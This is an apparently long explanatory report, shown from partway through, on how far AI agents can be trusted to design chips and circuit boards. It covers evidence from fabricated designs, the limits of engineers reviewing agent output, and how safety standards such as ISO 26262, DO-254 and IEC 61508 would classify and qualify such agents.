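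Quilter also lists the tests it had not yet done, including heat and power measurements, radio interference, the safety margin on fast signals, long-term reliability, and variation across larger batches. The memory controller adjusts itself to compensate for small imperfections, so a board can boot with very little margin left. That is acceptable for a prototype, but a company about to sell thousands of boards would need the remaining results, most of which come from measuring real hardware.

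### Redwood and the step from prototype to chip

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, makes the broadest claim. Its paper *Redwood* (2026) describes an accelerator that runs language models in small devices such as robots. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. The company's AI system then produced the RTL, testbenches, formal proofs and low-level software in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification. When the architects changed the specification, the system had a new, rechecked version running on hardware within 48 hours.

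The system tested every block until it reached 95% coverage. Coverage measures how much of the code and how many of the planned situations the tests have exercised, not the share of faults they found. Architect Labs then ran the design on an FPGA. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, repeats the developers' statement that the first version to leave simulation showed no errors there. That is encouraging if true, because an FPGA at 250 MHz can run through far more clock cycles than a simulator, so hidden faults have many more chances to appear.

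The performance claims are weaker. Buntz (2026) points out in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that the comparison with Nvidia's product is a projection. On the FPGA, Redwood produced 12.1 tokens a second with a small language model, while the Jetson produced 28. Architect Labs expects 49 tokens a second from a version made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process. If the gain came entirely from a faster clock, the chip would need to run at about 1 GHz, four times the FPGA's rate.

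Such projections need caution because Architect Labs' later Frostbite processor reached 800 MHz in early synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. A similar drop would remove most of Redwood's predicted lead over the Jetson. Architect Labs had not yet done Redwood's physical design when it published the figure. It was preparing a chip for a TSMC process, so even a working chip would not directly test the Samsung projection.

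### How much time people add

Some supporters object to human involvement mainly because it is slow. Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, argues that only an AI system that works by itself will change the industry. Li, who works at the start-up Nova Silicon, expects such a system to be "tens to hundreds of times faster" than design with a human in the loop, but gives no measurements.

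The reasoning behind this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Krishna and colleagues also cite. If people still do a share h of the original work at their old speed, and machines do the rest k times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. A project can go a hundred times faster only if people take up less than 1% of the original time, which is about five days for an 18-month chip project.

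Speedrun shows the limit in practice. The engineer's 38.5 hours of clean-up were 9% of the 428 hours quoted for a manual layout, so the job could have gone at most 11 times faster even if Quilter's software had finished instantly. Quilter advertises this speed-up, which leaves out the 27 hours of computing. Including them reduces it to about 6.5 times. Both figures also rely on the quoted 428 hours, because nobody laid out the boards by hand to measure the actual time.

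But this argument counts mostly against people doing detailed work, and much less against a short approval at the end. If an engineer spent two days reviewing a layout that took an agent two weeks, the project would still be far faster than before. The time needed for fabrication and testing also limits the gain from faster design. If a chip takes 18 months to design and six months to fabricate and test, an agent that cut the design time to two weeks would shorten the whole project from 24 months to six and a half, making it less than four times faster. Designing a hundred times faster would then save little more time than designing forty times faster. Krishna and colleagues make a more modest forecast than Li. They expect teams with experts guiding the agent to reach tape-out in three to six months instead of 18 to 36.

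Synopsys and Cadence describe progress towards autonomy in numbered levels, much like those for self-driving cars. Broadly, agents at Level 4 plan and adjust a series of tasks towards goals that engineers have set, while at Level 5 they would carry out the design with no routine human direction. The levels don't measure how many faults get through. A company could reach Level 5 with poor checks, or have excellent checks while its engineers still direct every step. The vendors' advertised time savings mostly come from their own trials or from customers they quote, and they are less likely to quote customers with disappointing results.

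### What has come back from a factory

Fabricating a chip tests its design much better than running another simulation, and several chips with AI-written parts have worked. An early example was QTCore-C1, a small 8-bit processor that researchers at New York University designed in 2023 through conversations with GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully fabricated* describes the finished chip running a Christmas light display. GPT-4 wrote the hardware code and helped fix faults, but people directed the conversation, and the processor was one block within a larger existing chip.

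*AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes an agent that designed part of an analogue chip, the I/O ring, which is the band of connections around the edge that links the chip to the outside. A factory made the ring as part of a 28-nanometre chip, and the team confirmed that it worked. On a wider set of test problems, just over 70% of the agent's rings passed both DRC and LVS. According to the paper, the agent cut the work from hours to minutes. It is a fair example of a useful but unreliable designer whose failures the tools can reject.

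The most commercially important case is OpenAI's accelerator, Jalapeño. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in one major unit and 10% in another, and reports that the changes were confirmed in the finished silicon. In work with AMD, OpenAI's model also rewrote circuits and used Synopsys tools to verify that each new version behaved like the old one. AMD has included some of these changes in a design it sent for manufacture.

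Rewriting an existing block suits automatic acceptance unusually well. The old circuit already defines what the new one must do, so a formal tool can compare the two for every allowed input. No one has to write a new specification or guess which tests matter. If the old block was wrong, the new one will be wrong in the same way, but the agent has not made anything worse. The engineers who designed Jalapeño had already decided what the chip should do, and comparing a new circuit with an older one cannot check that decision.

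Designs in which AI did more of the work are only now reaching factories. Mirfasihi and colleagues report that eleven designs from their competition, including an AES accelerator and a controller that checks data packets for errors, passed all the physical checks and were sent for fabrication. Mentors and professional engineers finalised nine of the eleven, so even if all the chips work, the result will partly reflect their skill. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project closer to what supporters have in mind, in which one person directed a group of agents and went from an empty code repository to a tape-out in five weeks. That work began in July 2026 and the paper appeared in August, too soon for a chip to have come back from the factory.

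One working chip from such a project would be weak evidence, because ordinary teams have historically had a 30% rate of first-silicon success. Three successes in a row would be more persuasive, since at that rate an ordinary team would manage them only about 3% of the time. For that comparison to hold, the chips would have to be as difficult as the ones behind the 30% figure, and the developers would have to announce all three attempts before they knew the results.

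## The case for engineers approving work at fixed points

Supporters of fixed approval points agree that automatic checks should reject most of an agent's bad designs, and they would let the agent run freely between approvals. But they want an engineer to approve the specification, the acceptance criteria, any exception to a rule, and the release to fabrication. Passing the automatic checks would qualify a design for an engineer's review but would not substitute for it.

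Synopsys supports approval by engineers even though it advertises its agents as autonomous. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that "human engineers will and must always be in the loop". According to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, customers choose where the checkpoints go and can "reduce intervention" as they gain confidence, so the approval points are not entirely fixed. A team might drop a checkpoint after twenty good designs in a row, but even if one design in a hundred had a serious fault, the team would have an 82% chance of seeing twenty good ones in a row. The article adds that no vendor has described when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer.

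Engineers who have worked with agents describe a similar division of labour. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Kentaro Yoshioka describes having agents design an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. He set the specification and acceptance criteria, and concluded that a person or an independent supervisor must verify the result and decide when to stop. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a processor that agents wrote while a human set the goals, approved the work and decided when it was finished. The project's incomplete records show 11 messages from the human and 115 simulations by the agents for three of the adopted changes.

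There is less testimony from board designers. David Wiens of Siemens writes that engineers regard AI "with a wary eye" and that it succeeds most on smaller tasks. In *Is AI in Design the Magic Tonic for All That Ails Us?* (2026), he dismisses stories of AI designing complete boards, saying they describe software prototypes, often of very simple boards. Engineers supplied the schematic for Quilter's working computer, so it is not quite a counterexample. In software, *Hedwig* (2026) reports that 11 of 21 experienced coding-agent users surveyed preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

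### Why a passing design may still need an engineer

Agents work from requirements that people have left incomplete. Verkor's requirements document, for example, listed no interrupt input for a processor that was supposed to run Linux. The tests can be incomplete too. Itoh and Kadomoto's agents changed the part of their processor that predicts where a program will go next. The new version was faster over 10 iterations of the CoreMark benchmark, but over 8,000 iterations it needed about 10% more clock cycles, because it entered a slower state at iteration 238 and stayed there. A full simulation took nearly four hours, which is a reason to use a short test, but a project that accepted designs on the short test would have kept the slower processor. The agents themselves rejected the change after two runs on an FPGA board. This example therefore supports controlling the acceptance criteria carefully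 more than it supports having people inspect the design.

Some decisions also have no single pass mark, and Tom's Hardware reports that this is a particular difficulty in physical layout. An agent might make a sensor board 10% smaller by moving the voltage regulator closer to the sensor, but the sensor would then read slightly warm. Both layouts obey the design rules, and which is better depends on whether customers care more about size or accuracy. In Yoshioka's project, an agent shrank a capacitor to fix a timing failure in slow transistors, and the converter became less accurate under normal conditions.

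Experienced designers also know criteria that nobody has written down. Before layout began, Yoshioka told every design agent to arrange the converter's capacitors around a common centre and to keep the resistance of the reference wiring low. A model may not know such conventions without being told. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a very small test of AI reviewers on five Python functions, each with a planted fault that broke a convention of its field. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, although the convention is to act when either does. The reviewers caught from none to all of these faults, depending on the field and the model. But software can check a convention once a company writes it down as a rule, which Yoshioka recommends. Engineers' judgement should be needed less as the written rules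 improve.

Finally, someone has to answer for the release. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about reviewing changes written by people and by AI. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3% of them when AI had written the change, compared with 14.6% when a person had. A participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reads AI output line by line because "I'm accountable for it". So a named approver has a personal reason to check carefully, apart from any legal responsibility, though this doesn't guarantee that they will find any faults. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a record of a human accepting a design does not establish that the design is correct.

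### Approving one board

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to design a small board that measures air temperature inside a sealed outdoor box. An engineer might approve the agent's work at four points.

| Approval point | What the engineer examines | Reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, before design starts | Each requirement as a number, with the test that will settle it; every assumption the agent made to fill a gap | A requirement with no test; an assumption that nobody has confirmed |
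| Schematic and parts list, before layout | The datasheet value behind each supply pin, signal level and part rating; heat and current calculations; ERC warnings the agent wants to ignore | A connection with no datasheet value behind it; a part too close to its limit; an ignored warning with no good reason |
| Layout, before the factory files | Images of every copper layer; positions of connectors, sensors and hot parts; a separate DRC run with the manufacturer's current rules | A change to the rule file; an exception the agent granted itself; a poor position that no rule forbids |
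| Release to fabrication | The exact files for the factory; a comparison with the approved design; unanswered comments; the quantity; the bring-up plan | Any unexplained change since the last approval; an open question about safety; a larger order than the evidence justifies |

Imagine that the original request asked for "a low-voltage supply" and the agent assumed 5 volts. The engineer knows that installers will connect 12 volts, so the specification should go back at the first approval. If the engineer misses the assumption, the schematic offers another chance. A linear regulator turns the unwanted voltage into heat:

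heat = (input voltage − output voltage) × current

With the assumed 5-volt supply, an output of 3.3 volts and a current of 0.1 amperes, the regulator produces 0.17 watts of heat. With the real 12-volt supply, it produces 0.87 watts. If the small package warms by 100°C per watt and the box reaches 50°C in summer, the regulator runs at 67°C on the assumed supply and 137°C on the real one, which is above the 125°C limit of many regulators. ERC would pass both versions, since every pin has a valid connection. The agent's own heat calculation would also pass because it would use 5 volts, so the engineer has to ask where that figure came from.

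Exceptions can't always wait for the next approval. If the agent cannot route a track with the required 0.2-millimetre clearance, it may propose 0.15. The factory may be able to make that at extra cost, so the engineer must decide whether to accept the change and should record why. At release, the engineer can also limit the approval, for example by accepting five prototypes but refusing an order for five hundred.

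Yoshioka's experiment suggests that a person may not need to be present at the middle approvals. His supervising agent stopped the design agents after layout, after simulation with the wiring included, and before the end, each time with a standard request. At the last stop, it asked them to list "anything that passes DRC and LVS but could still make the chip fail". These are good questions, but he notes that the same text could have gone into the first prompt. Another agent then verified the answers, and the design that started from a reference circuit reached sign-off with no further human help. On this evidence, engineers' approval matters most for the specification and the release. In between, an independent agent may be able to do much of the work if people have told it what counts as a pass.

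### How well people check automated work

Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that an engineer's approval adds much. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator has to watch for rare failures, although people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. When a failure occurs, the operator must take over a process that they rarely practise running. Even a perfectly attentive operator can't check the computer's decisions by making them again in time, because the company installed it to make those decisions better or faster than a person. The operator can only judge whether the results look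 acceptable.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means giving a system's output too much weight against other information. An engineer might make an error of omission by overlooking the hot regulator because the agent's report doesn't mention it, or an error of commission by changing a correct resistor because the agent flagged it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* summarises the review as finding that complacency and bias affect both novices and experts, and that training alone does not prevent the errors. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by the way people divide their attention, and people are more likely to skip independent checks when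 they have a lot to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, although the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

An approval point avoids part of Bainbridge's problem, because the engineer examines a finished design over hours or days instead of watching a screen for an alarm. But the engineer still has to judge work that the AI produced much faster than an engineer could, and that has already passed its checks.

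In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this situation in software. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and corrected the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

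In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they did the wrong thing, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the fault at once, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

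A second experiment is relevant to the first approval point, where an engineer has to approve acceptance criteria that an agent may have written. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions, which are statements that a program's output must satisfy. Language models had written the assertions, and the programmers judged whether each was correct. They judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones accurately, so they did no better than chance on the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases. Model-written explanations did not help overall, and incomplete ones made people more confident than no explanation did. The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes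 could be harder to see.

Knowing that AI helped write something does not seem to make reviewers stricter. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A label saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the ratings or the number of comments. Some participants left no comments on faulty code, so the researchers began to require at least one. The published results do not include the share of bugs found.

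Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with people's. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, against 19.4% for one written by a person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reports that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even after the automatic tests had passed. But in interviews with 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some treated test results as guarantees of correctness. Project records also suggest that review is less strict in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that AI-written changes were less likely to be reviewed by a second person, with a typical gap of about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers'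 comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46% for the rest.

Fewer comments could mean better code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether AI-labelled changes at one company led to more bug fixes. Developers were slightly more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change than within a week of their other changes, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin. This suggests that they were busier at those times, and there was no clear sign that lenient review had let more faults through. The data did not link each fix to the change that caused the fault, so the result is only suggestive.

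These results come from software, and no study appears to have measured what share of the faults in an agent's schematic, RTL or layout an engineer catches. That share could be higher or lower than in software. It might be higher because a board review can last for days and hardware reviewers know that a missed fault may delay a project by months, whereas one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. It might be lower because an engineer looking at a schematic often can't test a suspicion in seconds, as a programmer can by running the code. A board with hundreds of parts also has many more places where a fault could be than a single Python function.

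Even a 39% detection rate would be worth having, since it would remove more than a third of the faults that had passed every automatic check. But approval does harm if the company treats it as proof that the design is correct and cuts back on other tests. Adding a second reviewer has a limited benefit, because both reviewers tend to miss the same hard faults. If their misses were unrelated and each caught a share d of the faults, together they would catch 1 − (1 − d)². In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved the fault 8% of the time in the hardest task and 75% of the time in the easiest. If half of all faults were as hard as the first and half as easy as the second, one reviewer would catch about 42%. Two would catch about 55%, compared with the 66% given by the formula.

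### Ways to make the review stronger

One remedy is for engineers to form their own view before they see the agent's. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs, some of them starting from an automatic review. Those who did so concentrated on the places it pointed to, and found more minor problems than developers working unaided but no greater number of serious ones. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls this way of working "counterproductive", which is a little strong, since the experiment's summary reports no drop in serious problems found. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which people relied less on an AI system's recommendation when they had to decide before seeing it. On the sensor board, the engineer would trace the power supply from the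 datasheets before opening the agent's list of checks.

A company could measure how well its reviewers find faults by planting known faults in a copy of the design and counting how many they catch. If an engineer finds 8 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 40%. If the engineer also finds 6 real faults, the design probably contained about 15, of which about 9 remain. The estimate holds only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. With only 20 planted faults, the true rate could easily be from about 20% to 60%, so the company would have to collect results over many reviews. It would also have to make certain that the factory received the original files and not the copy.

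Planting faults on a large scale is practical, at least in software. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes putting small, plausible bugs into AI-written code for 917 students, though students are a poor guide to professional reviewers. Planted faults can be used to measure reviewers, and showing reviewers their results may also improve their performance. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the rise. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people.

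Checklists are the easiest remedy to adopt, but how well the evidence supports them depends on what they contain. An engineer told only to "check the power supply" is likely to make the same vague effort that failed in the Python tasks. A more useful item would tell the engineer to recalculate the regulator's temperature at the highest voltage an installer might connect. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili reported that reviewers with a general checklist found no more faults than reviewers with no method, while those who each looked for a particular class of fault found more. Kaufman and Murali's interviews fit this result, since programmers judged assertions more accurately when they could compare them with the requirements clause by clause.

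Submitting smaller changes should also help engineers catch faults. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, and labelling the author as AI or human had no clear effect. An agent could therefore submit the sensor board's power supply first, then the microcontroller, and after each approval show only what had changed. The engineer would still need to review the whole board once, because parts that are correct individually can cause faults in combination. For example, a regulator may be too close to a temperature sensor.

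### Losing the ability to judge

All of these remedies depend on the reviewer knowing what a good circuit looks like. Most engineers have learned this by drawing circuits, building them and finding out why they failed. Yoshioka worries that agents will take over this work, and asks where the next generation will learn which wire in a design matters most. He would like universities to teach students less about drawing layouts and more about spotting faults in them. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 feared that subtle bugs would get through review.

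The evidence on whether skill improves review is mixed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners resolved 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experienced programmers judged assertions better.

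Measurements of declining skill are rarer still, and the closest comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths. In examinations done without the aid, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. Doctors using such an aid still examine every patient themselves, whereas an engineer who only approves designs may stop drawing circuits.

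A company could maintain its engineers' skills by having them lay out an occasional block by hand and bring up the boards they approve. Bainbridge observed that the operators of her time had often learned their work by running the plant manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. Similarly, today's engineers learned to design before agents could do it for them, so the detection rates a company measures now may overstate the share of faults that later engineers will catch.

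## The case for accepting AI work only under tool-qualification rules

Supporters of the third position want the company to explain beforehand, in writing, why its process would catch the agent's mistakes. They would not accept a design just because it passed the checks or an engineer signed it. Safety engineers already make this kind of case for the software tools they use. They work out what a tool's errors could do and how likely the rest of the process is to catch them, and decide how much evidence they need about the tool itself. An agent would go through the same procedure as a simulator or a compiler. The procedure becomes stricter as the possible harm grows, so a chip that helps steer a car would need much more evidence than a temperature sensor in an outdoor box.

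### Why engineers trust synthesis and sign-off tools

Hardly anyone reads the netlist that a synthesis tool produces. It can contain millions of gates, and the tool has merged and rearranged so much logic that an engineer would struggle to recognise the RTL in it. Companies accept the netlist because a second program, an equivalence checker, compares it with the RTL.

The checker first pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. Two designs that start in the same state will stay in step if both registers in every pair always receive the same next value. Let x stand for the inputs and the current register values, f(x) for a register's next value according to the RTL, and g(x) for its next value according to the netlist. The checker looks for an x that gives:

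f(x) ⊕ g(x) = 1

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when two bits differ. If the checker proves that no such x exists, the two versions agree for every input. If it finds one, it reports it. Logic with 60 inputs has more than a billion billion input combinations, far too many to simulate, but a modern solver can often determine quickly whether the versions agree by using the logic's structure.

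A company can therefore trust a netlist without knowing how the synthesis tool works. But a netlist can match faulty RTL. Engineers also have to configure the checker, such as by setting which test circuits to ignore, and a wrong setting can hide a real difference. Some companies buy the checker and the synthesis tool from different suppliers so that both are less likely to contain the same error.

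Sign-off tools need a different kind of evidence, because they predict how a layout will behave once a factory has made it. Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips for others, certify these tools separately for each process. They typically compare a tool's results with more exact calculations and with measurements from test chips. TSMC regularly announces which Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens tools it has certified for a new process. Certification means that a tool measures a layout accurately on that process, but the tool can still approve a chip that does the wrong thing.

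Agents usually lack a reference as good as either of these, except when they rewrite an existing circuit, as OpenAI's model did for AMD. When an agent writes RTL from an English specification, an equivalence checker has no exact version of that specification to compare the RTL against.

### How the car standard classifies a tool

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers software tools in Part 8. The company makes two judgements, which Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* sets out. The first is tool impact (TI). It is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The second is tool error detection (TD), the company's confidence that it would prevent or detect a malfunction and the bad output that results. High confidence is TD1, medium confidence is TD2, and everything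 else is TD3. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools need qualification at TCL2 or TCL3 but not at TCL1. The level describes one use of a tool in one project, so the same software can be TCL1 in one company and TCL3 in another. Siemens complains about vendors who advertise that a tool has "achieved" a certain TCL, as if it were a grade. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls it a common misconception that every tool must be TCL1, since companies may use TCL2 and TCL3 tools after qualifying them.

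In *ISO 26262 Essentials*, Iskande describes four ways to qualify a tool. A company can show that it has already used the tool for the same purpose in similar conditions. It can assess the supplier's development process against a recognised standard. It can validate the tool by testing it. Or it can show that the supplier developed the tool under a safety standard such as ISO 26262. Siemens validates its own tools, on the grounds that auditing a process does not guarantee that anyone followed it.

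The standard accounts for possible harm through the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support For ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains that how strongly the standard recommends each qualification method depends on the TCL and the ASIL. But a TCL1 tool needs no qualification even at ASIL D. For such a tool, the protection has to come from the other work ASIL D requires, particularly the verification of the design.

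#### One agent, classified twice

Suppose a company has an agent write the RTL for part of a power-steering chip. The circuit must switch off the motor if the measured force and the commanded force disagree for 10 milliseconds. The agent wrongly assumes a 1 MHz clock and makes the circuit wait 10,000 cycles. The real clock runs at 500 kHz, so the motor stays on for 20 milliseconds.

In the first arrangement, a separate team writes the tests and formal properties from the requirements, without using the agent. The agent could introduce an error, so its impact is TI2. The team simulates the circuit with the real clock, and its test fails, revealing the agent's error. If the company can show that the team would catch the agent's other likely errors just as reliably, it can justify a detection rating of TD1. The agent is then rated TCL1 and needs no qualification.

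In the second arrangement, the agent also writes the only tests. It sets the simulated clock to 1 MHz, the circuit switches off after 10 milliseconds, and the test passes. The impact is still TI2, but the company now has little reason to expect to notice a misreading that appears in both the design and the tests. That makes the agent TD3 and therefore TCL3, even though the model and the RTL could be identical in both arrangements. The company could return to TCL1 by having engineers write the tests, which would probably be cheaper than qualifying the agent.

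Some cases between these two are less clear. For example, the team might write its tests with a second copy of the same model. Different people would be responsible for the tests, but both copies could make the same assumption about the clock. An assessor might reasonably allow TD2 at most. Siemens itself calls TD subjective and thinks tool vendors will find it hard to claim TD1 without strong evidence. An agent's supplier has even less evidence, because it cannot know how each customer will verify the results.

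### Aircraft and industrial equipment

Under DO-254, the standard for airborne electronics, the easiest way to avoid qualifying a tool is to check its output independently. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes how to apply the standard in *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), and EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) is the European counterpart. Both documents describe one acceptable way to comply and let companies propose others. Design assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. The FAA's guidance covers levels A to C.

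The company first identifies the tool, its version and the job it does. If the company will independently assess the tool's output, it doesn't have to qualify the tool. Otherwise it can try to show that the tool has a relevant history. If it can't, it has to qualify the tool. Semiconductor Engineering's *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs* explains that a basic qualification is enough for verification tools at levels A and B and for design tools at level C. Design tools at levels A and B need a more demanding one.

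Companies that design aircraft FPGAs commonly take the first route with their synthesis and layout software, checking its output and testing the finished device. The FAA expects this assessment to cover every error that the tool could introduce or fail to detect.

A company that avoids qualification still has to validate its requirements, and at levels A and B someone independent must do so. Engineers also have to review the detailed design against those requirements, check that each test suits the requirement it covers, and read the reports from synthesis and layout. An agent might write a processor in 12 hours, but all of this work would still be required. The burden is much lighter for a device that the FAA counts as simple, meaning that tests and analysis can cover its behaviour under all foreseeable conditions. A processor would not count as simple, but a circuit that replaces one byte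 with another easily should, because it has only 256 possible inputs.

The FAA has clarified that a tool counts as a verification tool if it generates test cases and uses coverage to decide when testing is complete. Some agents do this, such as Architect Labs' system, which wrote its own tests and ran them until each block reached 95% coverage. A company that wanted to use the system this way at level A or B would have to assess its output independently, show that the system has a relevant history, or qualify it. The FAA also warns that code coverage does not measure whether the tests are complete.

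The FAA also requires a company to supply data showing that a tool's history is relevant and credible, and for a design tool, history is not sufficient by itself. A run of good projects would therefore not be enough to clear an agent for a flight-critical chip.

Companies can also use DO-330, a separate standard for qualifying aviation tools, and the FAA accepts it as guidance for hardware. It has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest, as Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* outlines. The level comes from a table in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software:

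| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, where the company relies on the tool to drop some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault, in all other cases | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If a company applied the table to hardware, an agent that writes RTL would belong in the top row and one that only reviews it in the bottom row. The reviewing agent would move up a row if the company used its reports to justify cancelling some simulations. Under DO-178C, a company has to qualify a tool only when the tool replaces, shortens or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. If an agent's RTL goes through every review and test that an engineer's RTL would, the company has little to qualify.

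IEC 61508, the general standard behind much industrial safety equipment, sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor used for requirements, produces nothing that contributes to the finished program. A T2 tool tests or verifies the design, so its errors can hide a fault but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that becomes part of the result. An agent could be T1 when it tidies a requirements document, T2 when it writes tests and T3 when it writes RTL. For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool meets its specification or, where no such evidence exists, effective measures to control the failures it could cause. A developer using an agent would almost certainly have to rely on such measures.

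### Why an agent is hard to qualify directly

Suppose the steering company decides to qualify its agent anyway. Testing looks like the most promising method, because it does not require access to the inside of the model. A synthesis tool normally gives the same output for the same input and settings, so if it passes a test once, it will pass it again. An agent may write different RTL each time. The company would therefore have to estimate how often it is wrong. If the agent produces n typical designs and none has a fault, the company can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is no higher than about:

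3/n

Showing that fewer than one design in 1,000 is faulty would take about 3,000 designs in a row without a fault. Hsu's four processor runs cost an average of $2.45 each in tokens, so 3,000 would cost only about $7,400. The difficulty would be establishing whether all 3,000 designs were correct, which would require something better than the company's usual checks. The designs would also have to resemble the ones the company planned to build. Today's agents would certainly get some of the 3,000 wrong.

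When the provider released a new model, the company would have to qualify the tool again. Siemens says a certificate cannot cover future versions of even ordinary software, because new features and uses may change the reasoning behind it. The company could avoid forced updates by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own computers. It could also make the model always choose the most likely next token, which would remove most of the variation between runs. But a slightly different wording of the requirements could still produce a different design, with a different fault.

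The other three qualification methods need records that may not exist. A model released a few months ago has almost no history of use in similar projects. The supplier's development process is hard to assess because model providers rarely publish a full account of their training data, and even a complete list would not explain why the model wrote a particular line of RTL. A developer following a safety standard is expected to trace each required behaviour to the code that produces it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no engineer can identify the ones that make it read a clock frequency correctly.

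### Can checking the output take the place of qualification?

The usual reply is that the agent doesn't need to be qualified if something independent checks its output thoroughly enough. All three industries allow this. A comment below Iskande's article on the car standard recommends it, for instance by producing an output with two different tools and comparing the results. According to the comment, the people revising IEC 61508 for its third edition are trying to make this option more explicit.

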